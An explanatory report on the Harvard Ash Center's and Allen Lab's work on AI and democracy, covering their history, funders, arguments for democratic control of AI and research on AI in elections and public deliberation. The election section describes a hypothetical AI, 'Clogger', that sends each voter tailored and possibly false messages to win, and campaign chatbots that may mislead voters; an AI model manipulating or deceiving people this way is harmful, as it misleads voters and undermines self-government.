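# The Harvard Ash Center's work on AI, technology and democracy

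## What is the Ash Center, and who does its work on AI?

The Roy and Lila Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation is a research center at Harvard Kennedy School, the university's graduate school of public policy. It studies democracy, including who should control artificial intelligence, how the technology affects elections and public agencies, and whether governments can use it to hear more from the people they serve. Most of the center's AI work comes from one program, the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, which the political philosopher Danielle Allen directs.

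According to its *About* page, the Ash Center's mission is to develop ideas and practices for "equal and inclusive, multiracial and multiethnic democracy and self-government". The center grew out of two gifts. In 2001 the Ford Foundation gave the Kennedy School $50 million to support work on innovation and good practice in government. Two years later Roy Ash, who founded the modern Office of Management and Budget (the White House budget office), and his wife Lila endowed an institute to study democracy itself, because Ash thought scholars gave most of their attention to particular policies and programs. The center's work on technology began as part of its work on improving government, but now falls mostly under its study of democracy.

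Archon Fung, the director since July 2022, belongs with the second. He is a political scientist who studies public participation, deliberation and transparency, and his first degrees were in philosophy and physics. He had taught at the Kennedy School since 1999 when he became director. The Ash Center lists him among its experts on AI, along with Allen, her colleague Sarah Hubbard, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist James Waldo.

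### Technology in government before the Allen Lab

The Innovations in American Government Awards began in 1985, before the center existed, as a prize for public agencies that had found new ways to solve problems. The Ash Institute's *20th Anniversary Survey Report of the Innovations in American Government Award Winners* reports that the program recognized over 400 projects and gave them more than $20 million in grants. By 2018 the center had narrowed the award to one social problem a year, with a grand prize of $50,000.

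That year's theme was economic mobility, and Harvard Kennedy School named New York City's Supervised Release program as one of seven finalists. The program used a tool that drew on criminal and warrant histories and other data to identify people awaiting arraignment who posed a low or medium risk of reoffending or fleeing, so that judges could release them without bail. People at the center later took a warier view of such software. *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024; the Roadmap, for short) used predictive systems in bail decisions as its example of AI that can reinforce racial bias and, if judges rely on it too heavily, weaken the courts.

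The City University of New York won the 2020 award for a program that helps students finish an associate degree within three years, the student newspaper The Ticker reported. The award does not appear to have been given since. The Ash Center's *Programs* page now lists the whole Innovations in Government Program under past programs, with an archive of the winners.

Stephen Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis who also directed the awards, founded Data-Smart City Solutions in 2012 with money from Bloomberg Philanthropies to help cities use data in their management. The Ash Center (2014) described the thinking behind this kind of work in its magazine. Goldsmith and the law professor Susan Crawford had just argued in a book, *The Responsive City*, that even the best data analysis does little for residents unless someone at city hall leads. Robert Behn, another Kennedy School lecturer, had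 come to much the same view of the performance meetings that New York's police and Baltimore's mayor made famous. He thought the meetings work when the person in charge spends a great deal of time on them, and that many leaders don't. In 2021 Data-Smart City Solutions moved to Harvard's new Bloomberg Center for Cities, where it still runs. That center had grown out of a $32 million city leadership program at the Ash Center.

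Fung ran the third of these earlier efforts, the Technology and Democracy Fellowship. It brought people from technology companies and political organizations to Harvard for an academic year to teach practical workshops and work on their own projects. The six fellows of 2018–19 included staff of Facebook, Snap and Tumblr, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Ash Center introduces Technology and Democracy Fellows*. The Gazette named seven more for 2019–20, including Google's head of civic engagement and news outreach, and that appears to be the last cohort announced.

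One fellow, Hila Mehr, wrote an early Ash Center paper on AI in August 2017. She described six kinds of government problem that AI could help with, which Route Fifty's *AI strategies for improving citizen services* (2017) summarized as allocating resources, handling large datasets, shortages of experts, predictable scenarios, procedural tasks and diverse data. In practice this meant answering residents' questions, filling out documents and routing requests. Federal Times (2017) quoted her warning that "AI will not solve systemic problems in government" and that careless use could make problems of privacy and service delivery worse. Her paper is about how government can use AI, while the Allen Lab started with how a democracy should govern the technology.

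### The Allen Lab

The lab joined the Ash Center in 2023. Allen had directed Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics from 2015 until then. Democracy Fund (2023), a foundation whose board she had joined, still gave that as her title in April, and by November The Harvard Crimson (2023) was calling her director of the Allen Lab, so she probably changed posts around the middle of the year. A 2026 author note that still lists her as director of the Safra Center is out of date. Harvard University's *Danielle Allen* page currently lists her as a university professor, director of the Allen Lab, and director of the Democratic Knowledge Project-Learn, a civic education project at the Graduate School of Education.

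Allen's reasons for wanting such a lab are clear from an interview in Harvard Kennedy School's *faculty focus*. After her youngest cousin died by violence in 2009, she began working on criminal justice reform and found that even sensible proposals with support in both parties could not get through because government, especially the federal government, no longer worked. In 2013, Congress's approval rating was 9 percent, which she called her "red alert moment". She has since worked on what she calls democracy renovation, which means redesigning institutions so that they respond to people and reconnecting people with their power as citizens. She ran for governor of Massachusetts between 2020 and 2022, then joined the Kennedy School's faculty to pursue the policy side of this work.

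The Allen Lab is a democracy program that took up AI because of its interest in institutions. In *Setting the 2025-26 Agenda for the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation*, Allen listed technology, the economy and civil society among the areas in need of repair. She was applying her theory of power-sharing liberalism, which protects the right to take part in governing as firmly as the right to be left alone. Her particular complaint about digital technology is that online communication has removed the distance that the framers of the US Constitution counted on to keep extreme factions apart, while leaving in place the institutions that depended on that distance.

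The Ash Center's *Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation* page lists a small permanent staff of four: Allen, a senior lab director, a coordinator and Hubbard, the associate director for technology and democracy. Hubbard has a background in product development, was a senior fellow when she co-wrote the Roadmap, and has since become the lab's most regular author on AI after Allen. The lab also has a dozen fellows for 2026–27, most with one-year appointments, and a changing group of student researchers. This turnover helps explain why the lab's subjects range so widely. In autumn 2026, for instance, the Ash Center's home page featured a report by Hillary Lehr, a policy fellow, on AI in the midterm elections.

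### GETTING-Plurality and the idea behind it

Much of the lab's technology work runs through a research network called the Governance of Emerging Technology and Technology Innovations for Next-Generation Governance through Plurality, or GETTING-Plurality. Allen started it at the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics. The center's *Announcing New Research Network on the Governance of Emerging Technologies through Plurality* stated that the network's purpose was to learn how to govern new technologies for the sake of democracy and to use those technologies to govern better. The first areas of work included the ethics of generative models, new forms of digital ownership, strategy for regulators and "next-generation deliberation". The network moved with Allen, and by January 2024 the Roadmap's author notes placed it at the Allen Lab.

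Allison Stanger, a political scientist at Middlebury College, led it with Allen. The Ash Center's *Allen Lab* technology page lists her as senior fellow and co-director from February 2024 to January 2026, although the Roadmap already called her co-director in January 2024. She now appears among the lab's alumni, and the center lists no new co-director.

Plurality, in the network's sense, is the view that technology should support cooperation among many different people and kinds of intelligence. Its proponents reject the goal of leading AI companies, which is to build a single general intelligence that equals or surpasses humans at nearly everything. They think this goal rests on a mistaken view of intelligence, because they believe intelligence takes many forms and much of it happens in interactions between people. They favor tools that help people who differ reason and decide together,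 such as software that finds proposals on which opposed groups already agree. "How AI Fails Us", a 2021 paper by Allen and several co-authors, made an early version of this case. It is less settled whether machines count among the many kinds of intelligence. At the launch, the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics wrote of the plural nature of "human and (possibly) artificial intelligence", but the Ash Center now writes only of human intelligence.

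The word "plurality" owes much to Glen Weyl, an economist who founded and leads the Plural Technology Collaboratory, a special project of Microsoft Research. He is a senior adviser to GETTING-Plurality, and had earlier co-chaired the Safra Center's COVID-19 task force while Allen directed the center. At the Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality* workshop series, he discussed *Plurality: The Future of Collaborative Technology and Democracy*, an openly edited book he wrote with Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's minister of digital affairs, and many volunteers. The preface draws on a Mandarin word that means both "digital" and "plural", and the book's theme is technology that connects people across social differences. Tang is also linked to the network through a proposal with Stanger and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier to end Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for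 what their users post.

The Safra Center named nine outside partners for the network at the launch. Weyl founded two of them, the Plurality Institute and RadicalxChange, and works for a third, Microsoft Research. Two alumni of the network, Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth, co-founded a fourth, the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into AI. So when these organizations agree with the network, the agreement partly reflects the views of the same people.

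Membership in the network is loose, and most members hold their main job elsewhere, so a paper by a member is often not an Ash Center paper. The philosopher Seth Lazar is at the Australian National University, and Manon Revel is a postdoctoral researcher at Meta's AI research laboratory. Among the alumni, the Ash Center lists Zoë Hitzig as a research scientist at OpenAI and Shrey Jain as a researcher at Microsoft Research. The network has helped some people move, in both directions, between academic political theory and the companies that build AI.

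### Links with other Harvard centers

The lab also shares people with other Harvard centers. David Kidd, the Safra Center's chief assessment scientist, is a former lab member who wrote with Hubbard about whether AI models give trustworthy moral advice. Alex Pascal, a lab affiliate who writes on public AI, is executive director of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet. Shlomit Wagman, who co-wrote the Roadmap, was a faculty associate there.

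Mathias Risse, a member of the network, directs the Kennedy School's human rights center, formerly the Carr Center and now the Carr-Ryan Center. The center's *Technology and Human Rights Fellowship* took 10 to 15 virtual fellows a year until 2024, when it narrowed its focus to surveillance and democracy. One of its fellows, Andreas Haupt, is also in the network. The tie with the Bloomberg Center for Cities is more practical. The two organizations brought state and municipal officials together with civic technologists for a workshop on digital civic infrastructure in Massachusetts, the technology governments use to inform, hear from and serve residents. The lab then studied the subject across the state.

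### Who pays for it

The Roadmap acknowledges five funders of the network, without giving amounts: the Omidyar Network Fund, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, the consulting and accounting firm EY, Microsoft and the Ash Center itself. Hewlett has also supported the lab directly. Its *Harvard University* grant page describes money for a large conference on what should replace neoliberal economic policy, presumably the lab's "After Neoliberalism" conference.

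Microsoft thus funds the network and employs Weyl, one of the network's senior advisers. Nick Pyati, a member whom Allen and colleagues thank for his comments on the Roadmap, also works at Microsoft, on strategy, and Kinney Zalesne, one of the paper's six authors, is a former co-head of corporate strategy there. The author notes in the January 2024 version identify Zalesne only as a member of the network, and the competing interests entry is "Not applicable".

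Neither the lab nor the network seems to have publicly answered the obvious worry about a funder's influence, beyond the Ash Center's standard notice that its papers give the views of their authors. The lab's publications don't seem written to serve a sponsor. The Roadmap, which Weyl did not co-write, objects to a few Silicon Valley executives and investors controlling the direction of technology, and the lab promotes publicly run AI as a counterweight to corporate concentration. A funder could still influence the choice of subjects and people, though, and outsiders have no good way to check that. The declaration of competing interests doesn't mention the Microsoft connections, although it was the natural place to disclose them.

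## What is its case for democratic control of AI, and does it hold up?

The lab argues, roughly, that the companies building AI are pursuing the wrong goal, that this gives too few people too much power, and that a healthy democracy could steer the technology in a better direction. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) made most of this argument before the lab joined the Ash Center. The paper was issued in December 2021 not by the Ash Center but by the Carr Center for Human Rights Policy and the Justice, Health and Democracy Impact Initiative, a joint project of the Safra Center and two outside partners. Its seven authors include Allen, Weyl and the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in 2024 for work on institutions and prosperity.

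### The argument of "How AI Fails Us"

The paper criticizes "actually existing AI", meaning AI as the leading companies then funded and built it. The phrase plays on "actually existing socialism", a term that distinguished the Soviet system from the socialist ideal. The authors took the companies' aims from their own mission statements, such as OpenAI's promise of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They objected to three commitments, which were competition with humans, autonomy and centralization. They did not object to the underlying techniques, many of which they thought useful.

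Their complaint about human competition is mainly economic. Researchers who measure progress by whether a machine matches a person will work on machines that are about as good as people, and those are the ones that replace workers. Improving a machine that is far worse or far better than people at a task does workers much less harm, because few of them are then about to lose the work to it. The authors concluded that trying to surpass humans across many skills is the least productive direction for research. That doesn't quite follow, since the same reasoning could favor getting past human level quickly. Their example of a better choice was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Computers already did this better than people, and the results help medical researchers do their own work.

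On autonomy, Siddarth and colleagues argued that the companies misunderstand intelligence. People solve problems with the help of language, institutions and shared memory, and early humans, who lacked these, improved their stone tools very slowly. A machine that pursues a fixed objective on its own is also prone to Goodhart's Law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes it. Social media companies, for example, maximized clicks, which are easy to count but correlate poorly with customer satisfaction. Siddarth and colleagues also doubted that "general intelligence" means much. A universal machine can in theory compute anything that any other machine can, but only with unlimited time. In limited time, they wrote, different designs will be far better at different tasks.

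Centralization follows from the other two commitments. If a system is considered more intelligent the less it relies on people, its builders have reason to spend more money and involve fewer people. The paper's example is GPT-3, an early large language model built by a staff of about 150 with $1 billion that Microsoft invested through OpenAI. The authors calculated that the Soviet planning agency Gosplan had about the same ratio of investment to employees in 1975. The comparison is striking but a little unfair, because Gosplan planned a whole economy and OpenAI had competitors.

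The evidence on work is the most solid part of the paper. It comes from Acemoglu's research with the economist Pascual Restrepo, which distinguishes displacement, when machines take over tasks that people used to do, from reinstatement, when technology creates new tasks that people do better. From 1947 to 1987 the two roughly balanced, and labor's share of income held steady. Displacement then sped up while reinstatement slowed, and labor's share fell. Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed 50 to 70 percent of the rise in wage inequality over the period to automation. Productivity growth also halved, so workers were losing tasks to machines that weren't making the economy much richer. The authors concede, though, that this automation came from an older robotics tradition and did not use the tools people now call AI. The figures are therefore good evidence that automation can hurt workers for decades,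 but weaker evidence about language models.

The paper instead proposes "digital plurality", which has three commitments. Technology should complement people instead of replacing them (complementarity), it should help them take part in setting goals (participation), and many separate approaches should build on one another (mutualism). The authors trace the idea to Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory demonstrated windows and the mouse in 1968, and point to Wikipedia and to Taiwan's online platforms for public deliberation. By their account, more than half of Taiwan's 24 million people had used those platforms.

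They admit that they cannot measure the combined value of these projects, because nobody has tried to. The comparison is therefore lopsided, since it sets measured costs against promising examples. Social networks appear on both sides, because the paper credits the pluralist tradition with inventing them and blames optimization for the harm they later did.

### The record since 2021

Later events have seriously weakened the doubts about general intelligence. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September, according to the company's securities filing (Infobae, October 2026). General-purpose models now do both mathematics and programming, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction that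 specialized designs would win by a wide margin. "General intelligence" may still be a vague term, but companies have gained a great deal by pursuing it.

The claim that intelligence is social has held up better. The models learned from the writing of an enormous number of people, and they still often work alongside people. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that a person had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind. That share could fall quickly, so it would be unwise to rely on it much.

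Acemoglu has shifted his position somewhat. In an August 2026 interview for Fortune, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he said you need "your head in the sand" to think AI is a "stochastic parrot", a program that only strings plausible words together. He praised how AI now does mathematical proofs, but said the models need "a lot of detailed babysitting". He still wants governments to redirect the technology toward tools that make workers more effective.

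Acemoglu's economic forecast remains low. Two months earlier, in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) by about 0.55 percent over ten years, and that companies could profitably automate only about 5 percent of tasks in the near term. He said much larger gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence, which he doubted was near, partly because models fail to connect distant ideas across fields. The recent mathematics makes that last claim harder to defend.

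If he is wrong about this, very capable AI would undermine the 2021 argument's claim that pursuing human-level AI would not make societies much richer. It would also make the argument's other claim, that this pursuit would displace workers, more urgent. Acemoglu seems to see this, since he told Lichtenberg that, judging by history, revolution would be likely if 30 or 40 percent of new graduates couldn't find work.

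Evidence that AI is displacing workers is mixed so far. In the August interview, Acemoglu said that customer service employment had barely changed in recent years, and he credited the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson with the main work showing potential job losses. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) later reported an estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The researchers named AI only as a possible cause.

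The warning about concentrated power looks stronger. Siddarth and colleagues blamed the pursuit of autonomy, but a simpler explanation may be that advanced models are expensive to build. A model designed to assist people could need the same data centers and investors as one designed to replace them. If so, better design goals won't spread power by themselves, and governments will have to deal with ownership and control directly.

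### The Roadmap's argument

The Roadmap turns to what governments should do. Allen and colleagues compared the rules of China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found that each was mostly applying its existing outlook to AI. Britain, for instance, relied on its existing regulators, while China required AI services to reflect socialist values. The democracies' rules protected negative liberties, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, but the authors thought these rules neglected positive liberties, the rights people use to govern themselves together, such as voting and running for office. Power-sharing liberalism, which Allen set out in her 2023 book *Justice by Means of Democracy*, gives both kinds of liberty equal weight.

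Four propositions apply the theory to technology. The first is that technology should advance human flourishing. The second is that flourishing requires autonomy, because people need to choose their own course in life. The third is that autonomy requires democracy, because everyone lives under shared rules and people govern themselves fully only if they help shape those rules. The fourth is that autonomy depends on material conditions, so the economy should keep people in productive work instead of compensating them after machines replace them.

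The argument depends most on its third step, which is also the easiest to dispute. A single voter in a large country has almost no influence on its rules, so a skeptic could say that the voter's autonomy depends more on having good rules than on helping to make them. Allen's theory treats taking part as valuable in itself, and readers who don't share that view will find the argument for democratic control less compelling. The authors acknowledge that the step is a problem for non-democratic countries. They also hope their framework will help form a shared global vocabulary, but China's government seems unlikely to adopt this part of the framework.

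The paper's most useful distinction is between capabilities risk and interaction risk. In its bail example, a court uses software to predict which defendants will offend again. If the training data reflect racial bias, the predictions will repeat it, which is a capabilities risk because it comes from what the system itself does. The interaction risk is that judges come to rely on the software and hand over more and more of their decisions to it. The public may then lose faith in the courts, and the courts will grow weaker as institutions. Better data would reduce the bias but not the dependence, and judges might well rely more on a more accurate tool. Although the distinction is not perfectly clean, since the biased data came from police and courts, it shows that a regulator who only tests software will miss the interaction risks.

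Allen and colleagues then divided the work of governing AI into six tasks.

| Task | Main recommendation |
|---|---|
| Blocking and mitigating harm | Widen the focus from individual harm to systemic risk, with an AI regulatory body to coordinate existing agencies |
| Seeing and mastering emergent capabilities | Have that body license and oversee laboratories whose models may bring new capabilities |
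| Blocking bad actors | Make AI systems easier to audit, and build tools that authenticate content |
| Steering toward public goods | Fund research into benefits that companies have little reason to pursue |
| Building human capital | Expect technical graduates to do national service at some point in their careers |
| Sustaining democratic steering capacity | Adopt ranked-choice or approval voting and nonpartisan primaries |

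The regulation is lighter than the word "license" suggests. Makers of low-risk tools would classify their own products and apply to an industry board for a certificate, and the regulator would audit the board's catalog.

The paper proposes voting reforms as a response to generative AI, which makes toxic campaign material easy to produce. Under ranked-choice voting, where voters list candidates in order of preference, a candidate who also wants to be the second choice of a rival's supporters has less to gain from attacking the rival. Whether this happens in practice is an open question. The paper recommends that governments adopt such reforms, although its discussion calls for political scientists to keep studying them.

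The journal *AI and Ethics* published a revised version in 2025, with Omoaholo Omoakhalen as a seventh author. It has much the same structure and the same six tasks, but Allen and colleagues now count 17 recommendations, where the lists in the 2024 version add up to 16. They also give the theory more prominence. Power-sharing liberalism was the third of four steps in the earlier abstract, but they now introduce it near the start as the framework that will give humanity "its best chance" of enjoying AI's benefits while avoiding its dangers.

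### Europe's law and the international models

The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk, banning some and placing requirements on others. Allen and colleagues called its list of high-risk uses impressive but made three criticisms of the law. It often overlooks harm that occurs while companies develop AI, such as poor working conditions and damage to the climate. It fails to ban some very dangerous uses, including facial recognition systems linked to human rights abuses. And it has no strategy for spotting new kinds of harm as systems become more powerful.

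The authors worked largely from the 2021 proposal because the final text was not yet public. Their third criticism is out of date, because the law the EU adopted in 2024 puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Allen now says Europe has regulated technology companies better than the United States has.

The Roadmap proposes a global accord with two commitments: no first use of generative models against civilians or digital infrastructure, and no unregulated release of such models as open source. It suggests two existing bodies as templates: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs, and the intergovernmental Financial Action Task Force, which sets policy on money laundering. An AI counterpart to the IAEA would leave states free to govern AI at home if they pledged not to be the first to use AI weapons against another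 country's civilians.

The second pattern seems to fit better because it works through standards that countries write into their own laws. IAEA inspectors can account for uranium, but inspectors would have much less to examine when checking a pledge about how a country will use software. The Roadmap does not explain who would check such a pledge or how.

### Present harms and extreme risks

Some people who work on AI governance worry most about present harms, such as biased software, while others worry most about future systems that could kill enormous numbers of people. Allen and colleagues call the choice between these concerns "a false dichotomy". They consider it an organizational problem rather than a philosophical one, because existing agencies can deal with present harms while a new agency or task force watches for dangerous capabilities.

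This was a change for Allen. Siddarth and colleagues had described AI researchers as trapped in thinking about how to control superintelligence, and had warned that safety work could do harm by making the companies' project look respectable. Two years later, the Roadmap still said that people who worry about extreme risk take cues from science fiction, but it also proposed an office and a budget to address that risk.

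The claim is sound as practical advice. Governments pay for both traffic police and pandemic planning without first settling which matters more. But they must still decide how to divide the money. A legislature that can afford a hundred new inspectors has to choose how many will examine hiring software and how many will test the most advanced models. That choice depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and on how to weigh a small chance of an immense loss against smaller harms that are certain. The first is a question of fact on which experts disagree, and the second is a philosophical question of the kind the authors say is absent.

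The quarrel also has a social side, which *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes as an emerging "identity-based conflict" between the two camps. Separate agencies might calm that conflict by giving each camp something to do, but they might also entrench it, since each camp would then have an institution to defend.

Rob Reich, who holds a chair in the social ethics of technology at Stanford, commented on the paper when Allen and colleagues presented it at a GETTING-Plurality workshop. Little published criticism addresses the Roadmap by name. The closest is *Artificial intelligence, the common good, and the democratic deficit in AI governance* (Coeckelbergh, 2025), in the same journal, which objects to a "technocratic shortcut" that hides how political the subject is. Coeckelbergh was writing about AI governance in general, but his objection also applies to the idea that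 better organization can settle a dispute about priorities. Allen and colleagues could fairly answer that their sixth task is meant to keep the agencies accountable to voters. Even so, the paper gives most of the new powers to federal departments and mentions citizens' assemblies only as a possible experiment in how AI companies govern themselves.

### What Allen herself has argued

Allen signed the open letter of March 2023 that called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Harvard Kennedy School named her among those calling for the pause, and she confirmed it in her Washington Post column, *The next level of AI is approaching. Our democracy isn't ready* (2023). Many supporters of the letter feared the machines themselves, but Allen was at least as worried about the government. In the column, as excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's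 *This advance will increase productivity but also supercharge dislocation* (2023), she wrote that a healthy democracy could govern the technology and plan for the economic upheaval, but she worried that American democracy was not ready to do so.

Weyl and Allen (2024) name two threats to democracy in *The Real Dangers of Generative AI*. In "collapse", deception spreads so widely that people can no longer rely on the information they need to govern themselves. In "singularity", the cost of building models and the race to build them leave a few companies or governments with power that no electorate can check. Jackson and Woolley (2025) share the second worry in *AI's Real Dangers For Democracy*, and warn that AI could help concentrate wealth and power until only the facade of democracy is left.

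Measures against the misuse of AI can strengthen the large companies whose power Allen wants to reduce. The Roadmap proposes licensing laboratories and restricting open-source release. These measures may keep dangerous tools from people who would misuse them, but they also favor large companies that can afford to comply.

By 2026 she was emphasizing that power more. In an interview with Gultasli (*Prof. Allen*), she called for a new era of trust-busting and a formal bill of rights against the powers of AI. She compared today's technology companies to the East India Company, which the British state allowed to grow and then struggled to control, and said that nation-states can win this time too, after a very hard struggle. She still held the view of intelligence in "How AI Fails Us", and added that machine intelligence is "also multiple".

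Asked how governments should regulate AI, she told Gultasli that specific rules are "the wrong level" at which to start. She argued that the United States must first reduce the influence of money in politics and restore voting rights, because otherwise people allied with the technology companies will decide the rules. She now puts democratic reform first, though it was the last of six tasks in the Roadmap. She may well be right about who holds power, but the order is risky. Electoral reform takes many years, and in the same interview she said that the speed of AI's development concerns her most. If regulation has to wait for democratic reform, the companies will be largely unregulated during those years.

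## What has its research found about AI in politics, government and moral advice?

The Ash Center has published much more argument about AI than measurement. Its main experiment tested how AI models respond to moral dilemmas, and its researchers have also studied the technology that Massachusetts towns use. Most of its other work on AI in politics consists of reviews of other people's research, workshop reports and accounts by people who built the tools.

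### Campaigns and elections

Fung and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig gave an early warning about AI in elections in a thought experiment, *How AI Could Take Over Elections* (Fung, 2023). They wrote it a few weeks after a Senate hearing on AI at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was concerned that people might use language models to manipulate voters in one-on-one conversations (Equality by Lot, *Fung and Lessig*, 2023).

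Fung and Lessig imagined a machine called Clogger that runs a political campaign solely to get its client elected. It would write a different message for each voter, observe the reaction, and adjust the next message to make a vote for its client more likely. The messages would not need to be true, or even about politics. If both sides used such machines, the side with the better machine might win even if its candidate was worse.

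Many of the threats that people had predicted did not materialize in 2024. *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) describes a robocall that imitated President Biden and urged people not to vote in a primary, and Russian attempts to interfere using generative AI. But the incidents were mostly familiar kinds of deception made cheaper, and no campaign appears to have run anything like Clogger. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, places the fears in a "cycle of technology panics" and argues that they distract from structural threats such as voter disenfranchisement.

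By May 2026 Fung was writing about the subject in more measured terms. Fung co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (Flanigan, Foos and colleagues, 2026) with Bailey Flanigan, a former postdoctoral fellow at the center, and others. The paper reviews what generative AI is doing to campaigns, election administration, social movements and citizen deliberation. It borrows a method from labor economics in which researchers divide a job into tasks and judge whether a machine can replace the person doing each task, help them or make no difference.

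The method shows that AI affects campaigns, election offices and movements differently. Campaigns can produce material faster with AI, which has shown more persuasive power than traditional methods. Election offices have adopted little AI because language models sometimes invent facts, and they limit it to back-office tasks. In movements, AI helps organizers mobilize people under hostile governments. Flanigan and colleagues concluded that AI's effect on democracy depends on how organizations use it and on competition, regulation and political leadership, as well as technical capability.

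That conclusion is hard to test because almost any outcome would fit it, but the November 2026 midterms offer some support. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported that the spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount and that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Both parties could buy much the same tools, so the gap between them probably reflects campaigns' choices. The comparison with 2024 is less informative because it implies that the 2024 total was only about $60,000.

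Schneier, a senior fellow at the center, and Nathan Sanders had predicted such a gap a year earlier. In *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (Schneier on Security, 2025), they expected one side to use most of the AI and thought Republicans were better placed to do so. They were right about the ads, but spending figures can't show whether the ads won votes.

During the midterms, a growing number of campaigns also used chatbots to text voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. These chatbots were closer to Clogger. They could hold thousands of conversations in a day, record what people cared about and, in some cases, try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in West Virginia, used one. He described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but said he wanted voters to feel that someone was listening.

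Campaign staff load these systems with approved material and instruct them how to talk to voters, whereas Clogger would devise its own strategy. Even with this control, Bayar (2026) warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that voters may receive false information or promises that the campaign does not endorse. Foos, who also co-wrote the chapter, argues in *The use of AI by election campaigns* that the reach of such messaging will depend on how countries regulate access to personal data.

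Chatbots also seem to persuade people most when they discuss evidence calmly and acknowledge concerns, according to studies described by the think tank AEI. They did worse with tactics such as storytelling or stirring up anger. This is somewhat reassuring, since many people feared otherwise, although a calm message can still be false.

Few voters turned to chatbots for election information. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8 percent of US adults said they had done so for the 2026 election. It also describes an audit in which Kevin Greene of Princeton found that chatbots answered most questions about voter eligibility and when, where and how to vote accurately about 92 to 95 percent of the time. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish. An error rate of 5 to 8 percent is high for someone who needs to know where to vote, which helps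 explain why election officials remain cautious.

### Democracy movements

The Nonviolent Action Lab, another Ash Center program, studies whether activists can use AI against authoritarian governments. It held a workshop in December 2024. *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, 2025) later reported that movements were adopting the tools slowly and might be falling further behind their opponents. A second workshop followed a year later, and *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) lists 24 participants, including scholars, organizers and technologists.

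They largely agreed that refusing to use AI would put movements at a disadvantage, that people should remain responsible for strategy, and that activists need a shared code of conduct. They were less sure how AI would affect organizing. Software that takes over routine work could free organizers to meet people, but newcomers may learn to organize by doing that work, so automating it could leave a movement with fewer skilled leaders later.

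Some participants had used chatbots for outreach and were surprised that many people responded well even when they knew they weren't talking to a human. The participants suspected that people liked getting a reply that took account of what they had said, but the report includes no response rates or comparison group. The agreement among participants is also weak evidence, since people who attend a workshop on using AI are likely to see some use for it. Chenoweth and colleagues recognized the need for better evidence and planned to evaluate promising tools in fall and winter 2026.

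*AI-powered bots and electoral participation* describes Cheo, a chatbot that a team of Venezuelan activists built for the opposition's presidential primary in October 2023. Its author, Isabella Picón, belonged to the team and later became a research fellow at the lab. The opposition ran the vote without the government's voting centers and put many polling places in private homes. When the authorities cracked down on the hosts, organizers sometimes had to move a polling place within hours of its opening. Cheo told people where to go. The team chose a language model that could interpret informal Venezuelan Spanish and had a low risk of returning wrong information.

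Cheo helped 26,300 voters find their polling places, according to Picón. The team relaunched it on WhatsApp before the July 2024 presidential election, this time to help poll workers get the training and certificates they needed. It notified 2,300 poll workers about their training status, and 158,000 people signed up and used it.

A separate bot, Toma El Control ("take control"), collected reports of interference on election day. Users reported incidents at 2,004 of the country's 15,797 voting centers, sometimes with photographs and video. Picón cautions that the reports were not a probability sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common interference was. She was also describing her own team's work. Her figures show that a small team could reach many people under a hostile government, but not how many of those people would have found their polling place anyway.

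### Turning comments into policy

The Allen Lab's interest in deliberation starts from the problem that public comment processes produce "volume no human can read", in the words of the Ash Center's *Digital Civic Infrastructure*. In February 2026, the lab published *The Ecosystem of Deliberative Technologies for Public Input*, which is about tools meant to connect what people tell their governments with what the governments then do.

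Flanigan and colleagues discuss two such tools. Taiwan's vTaiwan process has used Polis, software in which people write short statements and vote on one another's. Polis groups people who vote alike, then picks out statements that opposing groups both support. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine takes longer written opinions from each member of a group, drafts a statement that it predicts they will accept, and revises the draft after they criticize it. Both tools favor statements that people agree on, which helps in finding a compromise but may hide a minority view that deserves attention.

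A commentary listed on the Ash Center's *Democracy and AI* page describes Engaged California as the nation's first state-run deliberation program. Its pilot dealt with recovery from the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. An opinion article in the Miami Herald reports that more than 900 people affected by the fires used the state's platform and left more than 1,300 comments about what they needed. Participants then weighed 19 policy options and sent state and local governments an action plan.

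Reducing 1,300 comments to 19 options makes the exercise manageable, but whoever writes the options, with or without software, decides what participants can choose between. Participants in the pilot had also chosen to take part, so their priorities may differ from those of other people who lost homes.

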